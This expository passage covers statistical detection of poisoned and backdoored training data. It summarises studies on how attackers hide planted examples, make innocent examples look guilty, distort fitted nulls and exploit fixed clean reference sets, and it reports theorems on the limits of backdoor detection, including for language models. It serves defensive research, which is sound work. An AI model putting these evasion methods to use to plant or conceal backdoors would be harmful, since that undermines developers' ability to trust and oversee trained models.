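People who plant training data on purpose may know which detector the developer uses and design the data to defeat it. They can always try to lower power by making the planted examples harder to find. To break the FDR guarantee, they have to make innocent examples look guilty, because the guarantee limits only how often the procedure flags innocent examples. Guarantees that rest on random choices the developer makes after the data is final resist this well, but those that rest on a trusted outside source or a fitted curve can fail.

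### Hiding the planted examples

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (Chen, Szechtman and Seri, 2025) points out that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds whatever the p-values of the examples behind the behavior. If 250 planted documents score like ordinary ones, the list of flagged documents will probably be empty, so an empty list is no evidence that the data is clean.

Standard influence functions can underrate a planted example even if nobody tried to hide it, because they ignore how removing the example changes the Hessian. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this one example at a time. For logistic regression, it multiplies the standard estimate by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, a measure from 0 to 1 of how strongly the model depends on that example alone. This factor is above 1 and differs between examples,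 so the standard scores are too low and can be in the wrong order. The error is largest when the number of parameters is close to or above the number of training examples.

In one test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabeled photograph to the training data of a classifier for trucks and cars, then estimated how removing it would change the model's prediction for that photograph. The standard formula tended to underestimate the change, while the rescaled version came much closer. They tested only logistic regression and don't expect their method to be a secure general defense against poisoning.

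Planting more examples than necessary can also hide them. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and trained models on random halves of the data. Each half contained so many poisoned images that a few more or fewer made no difference. Even a calculation that used the true list of poisoned images scored a poisoned image above a clean one only 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When each subset held 30% of the data instead of 50%, the figure rose to 99%. Varying the subset size, as Lin and colleagues did in their knockoff experiments, guards against this problem.

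### Making innocent examples look guilty

An attacker may want to get someone else blamed, or to bury the true flags among false ones. Chen and colleagues studied a worst-case adversary who sees all the p-values, knows which examples are innocent and can change a few p-values before the procedure runs. They simulated 1,000 tests with 100 culprits and a target FDR of 10%. The table shows the resulting FDR for two culprit strengths, measured in standard deviations above the innocent average.

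| Innocent p-values changed | Culprits average 1 | Culprits average 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 75% | 14% |
| 10 | 84% | 36% |
| 100 | 91% | 72% |

When culprits are weak, the procedure keeps the FDR low mainly by returning empty lists. Forcing one innocent example onto an empty list makes the list entirely false. The FDP of a long list is much harder to raise. If a list from a million examples contains 225 culprits and 25 false flags, forcing another 25 innocent examples onto it raises the FDP from 10% to about 19%. Raising it to 50% would take about 180 forced examples.

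Conformal p-values are vulnerable to the same adversary. In a test on credit card data with 900 genuine transactions and 100 frauds, changing 20 p-values raised the average FDP from 9% to 31%.

Real attackers have far less control, because they write their data before training and never see the p-values. But they may still influence scores indirectly. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studied ten participants who train a shared image classifier without pooling their data and receive scores for their contributions. By manipulating its contribution, one participant rose from last place to between second and seventh in nine combinations of dataset and model. The classifier's accuracy fell by at most 4.4 percentage points and sometimes rose. A standard filter for unusual contributions caught the manipulator at most 2% of the time.

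The innocent participants' shares of the credit shifted too, partly because the shares have to add up to 100%. The study shows that scores can be manipulated even when the ranking is good and the model is accurate. But the scores measure how much each participant helped, not each document, so the study doesn't show that an attacker could get a particular document blamed for bad behavior.

### Three methods under attack

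The table compares three ways of judging whether a score is unusual. The entries follow from how the methods work, not from experiments with real attackers.

| What the attacker achieves | Conformal p-values | Coin-flip knockoffs | Fitted empirical null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted examples look ordinary | lower power | lower power | lower power |
| Planted examples enter the clean set | usually lower power, with at most a small rise in the FDR | no clean set to attack | no clean set, but planted examples can distort the curve |
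| Innocent examples score high without affecting the behavior | the FDR guarantee holds with a random clean set, but not with one from a separate source | the FDR guarantee holds | the FDR guarantee fails |

Suppose an attacker gives 25 innocent documents in a million higher scores than the planted ones. The developer then draws 40,000 examples at random from the training data as a clean set. There is about a 64% chance that this set includes at least one of the 25, in which case no planted document outscores the whole clean set and the procedure flags nothing. In the remaining draws, all 25 innocent documents can be flagged. The FDR stays at or below 10% because the draw is random, but in most draws the attacker has kept the procedure from flagging anything.

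The reference set has to be drawn after the attacker's last chance to act. Chen and colleagues' adversary could break the conformal guarantee because the reference set was already in place when it changed the other transactions' p-values. A clean reference set from a trusted encyclopedia has the same weakness, because it can't contain any of the 25 documents.

Planted examples that slip into the clean set have the same effect as accidental contamination. They make the test too cautious if they score high and can raise the FDR only slightly if they score low. When they make up a share c of the clean set, the limit on the FDR rises from q to q/(1 − c), so 10% contamination raises a limit of 10% to about 11%.

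Coin-flip knockoffs give the strongest protection. The developer flips the coins after the data is final, so an attacker can't affect which of an example's two columns is the original. If a document has no effect on the models' behavior in any subset, it is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, whatever else the attacker planted. This holds only if the attacker can't predict the coin flips or tamper with the training runs. Permutation tests based on new training runs have the same advantage.

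Even so, an innocent person can get the blame. If planted documents cause the behavior only in combination with a page that someone else wrote in good faith, that page contributes to the behavior, so flagging it is correct under the knockoff null hypothesis. But accusing its author of planting it would be wrong.

A fitted empirical null offers no such protection. The developer fits the curve to the middle of the scores, so 25 extreme scores hardly change it, and the procedure would flag all 25 documents. An attacker could also plant data to distort the curve. If this made the fitted standard deviation 10% too small, a cut-off meant to flag 25 innocent examples in a million would flag about 130. But when the developer estimates the spread from the middle half of the scores, shrinking it that much would take tens of thousands of planted examples, far more than a backdoor needs.

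### Can anyone tell a planted pattern from a natural one?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without further assumptions, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. In one demonstration, they pasted hats onto cats in ImageNet photographs without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a photograph of something else then made the trained model more likely to classify it as a cat. The altered photographs look fairly plausible, and an unaltered dataset with many cats in hats could teach a model the same shortcut.

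Models can learn shortcuts from data that nobody has tampered with. For example, a model trained on ordinary ImageNet data may classify a photograph as a tennis ball because someone added a small tennis ball to it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, discusses such "natural Trojans" and suggests that accidental biases in how people collect data can produce them.

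This is a serious problem for the provenance null hypothesis, that nobody planted the example, but not for null hypotheses about effects. Retraining without the photographs of cats in hats would show that they cause the shortcut, regardless of who added them.

Detecting planted data therefore requires an assumption about the attack or the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues find that some defenses rely on poisoned examples forming a separate cluster in the model's internal representations, and others on the trigger being small or on poisoned examples not improving accuracy on clean data. Attackers who know the assumption can design an attack that violates it.

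Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defense would have no reason to look for the planted one first. They prove that an exact search finds the poisoned examples if this assumption holds and the influence estimates are accurate enough. But that search takes too long and requires knowing how many examples are poisoned, so they use an approximation.

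In eight experiments on CIFAR-10, the top-scoring 10% of training images, or 20% in one case, were removed and the models retrained. After retraining, the models correctly classified at least 83% of images with the trigger, compared with as few as 11% before. This repaired the models, but the removed images were not an accurate list of the poisoned ones. Where 1.5% of the training images were poisoned, at least 85% of those removed were clean.

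Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, turned the argument into a theorem. Their detector is given the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, and has to decide whether the set contains a backdoor. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing, even with extra clean samples.

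Guessing here means that the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to 100%. A test can still keep false alarms at 5%, but there will be some attack for which it misses about 95% of the poisoned datasets. The theorem therefore allows a guaranteed limit on false alarms but rules out guaranteed power against every attack. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can work against specific kinds of attack. They also observe that almost all studies of defenses test only backdoored models, and so don't report how often the defense raises a false alarm on a clean one.

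### A test for attacks that work

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, conclude that any attack strong enough to work can be detected when the developer also has a version of the dataset known to be clean. This doesn't conflict with the previous result, which doesn't assume a clean version. Their conformal separability test checks whether the clean and suspect datasets support different labels for the same input.

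1. For each possible label, compute one conformal p-value from the clean dataset and another from the suspect dataset.
2. Keep the smaller of the two p-values for each label.
3. Take the largest of these numbers. If it is at or below a threshold ε, no label is plausible under both datasets, and the test flags the input.

If the two datasets are independent and each is exchangeable, the test flags an input with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or about 10% when ε is 5%. Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an input if only the attacker's label is plausible under the poisoned dataset and that label is implausible under the clean one. No label is then plausible under both, so the test must flag the input, a conclusion that follows mostly from the definition of an effective attack.

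The theorem covers attackers with unlimited computing power, but it applies only to data with a finite set of labels and to attacks that alter existing examples rather than add new ones. The developer also needs inputs that contain the trigger, since the two datasets may agree on all other inputs.

In the experiments, the two datasets were the same training images before and after poisoning. The researchers tested 500 images with the trigger and 500 without it, none used in training. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the test missed at most 1.4% of the triggered images and flagged 1.6% of the clean ones. On traffic signs, it flagged no clean images but missed 1.4% to 14.3% of the triggered ones, depending on ε. Against a subtler attack without a visible trigger, it missed 9% and had a false positive rate of 3%.

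The theorem is about a pair of datasets, and the experiments flag individual test images, so neither identifies suspicious training examples. Even if a method that flagged training examples had the same 1.6% false positive rate, nearly all its flags would be wrong when poisoned examples are rare. A developer who still has the clean dataset could find the altered examples by comparing the files.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines what developers can learn from caught inputs that trigger a backdoor, when the attacker planted the trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples. A developer with full access to the model and as many labeled examples of the rule as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule. The model learned it from such examples, so the developer can repeat the attacker's training. By the same reasoning, an attacker can't plant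 a rule that is too hard to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

Kaneko's proof doesn't cover detecting a backdoor or finding the poisoned training examples. A developer could search the training data for examples that match the reconstructed rule, but some matches might not be poisoned, such as ordinary photographs of cats in hats.
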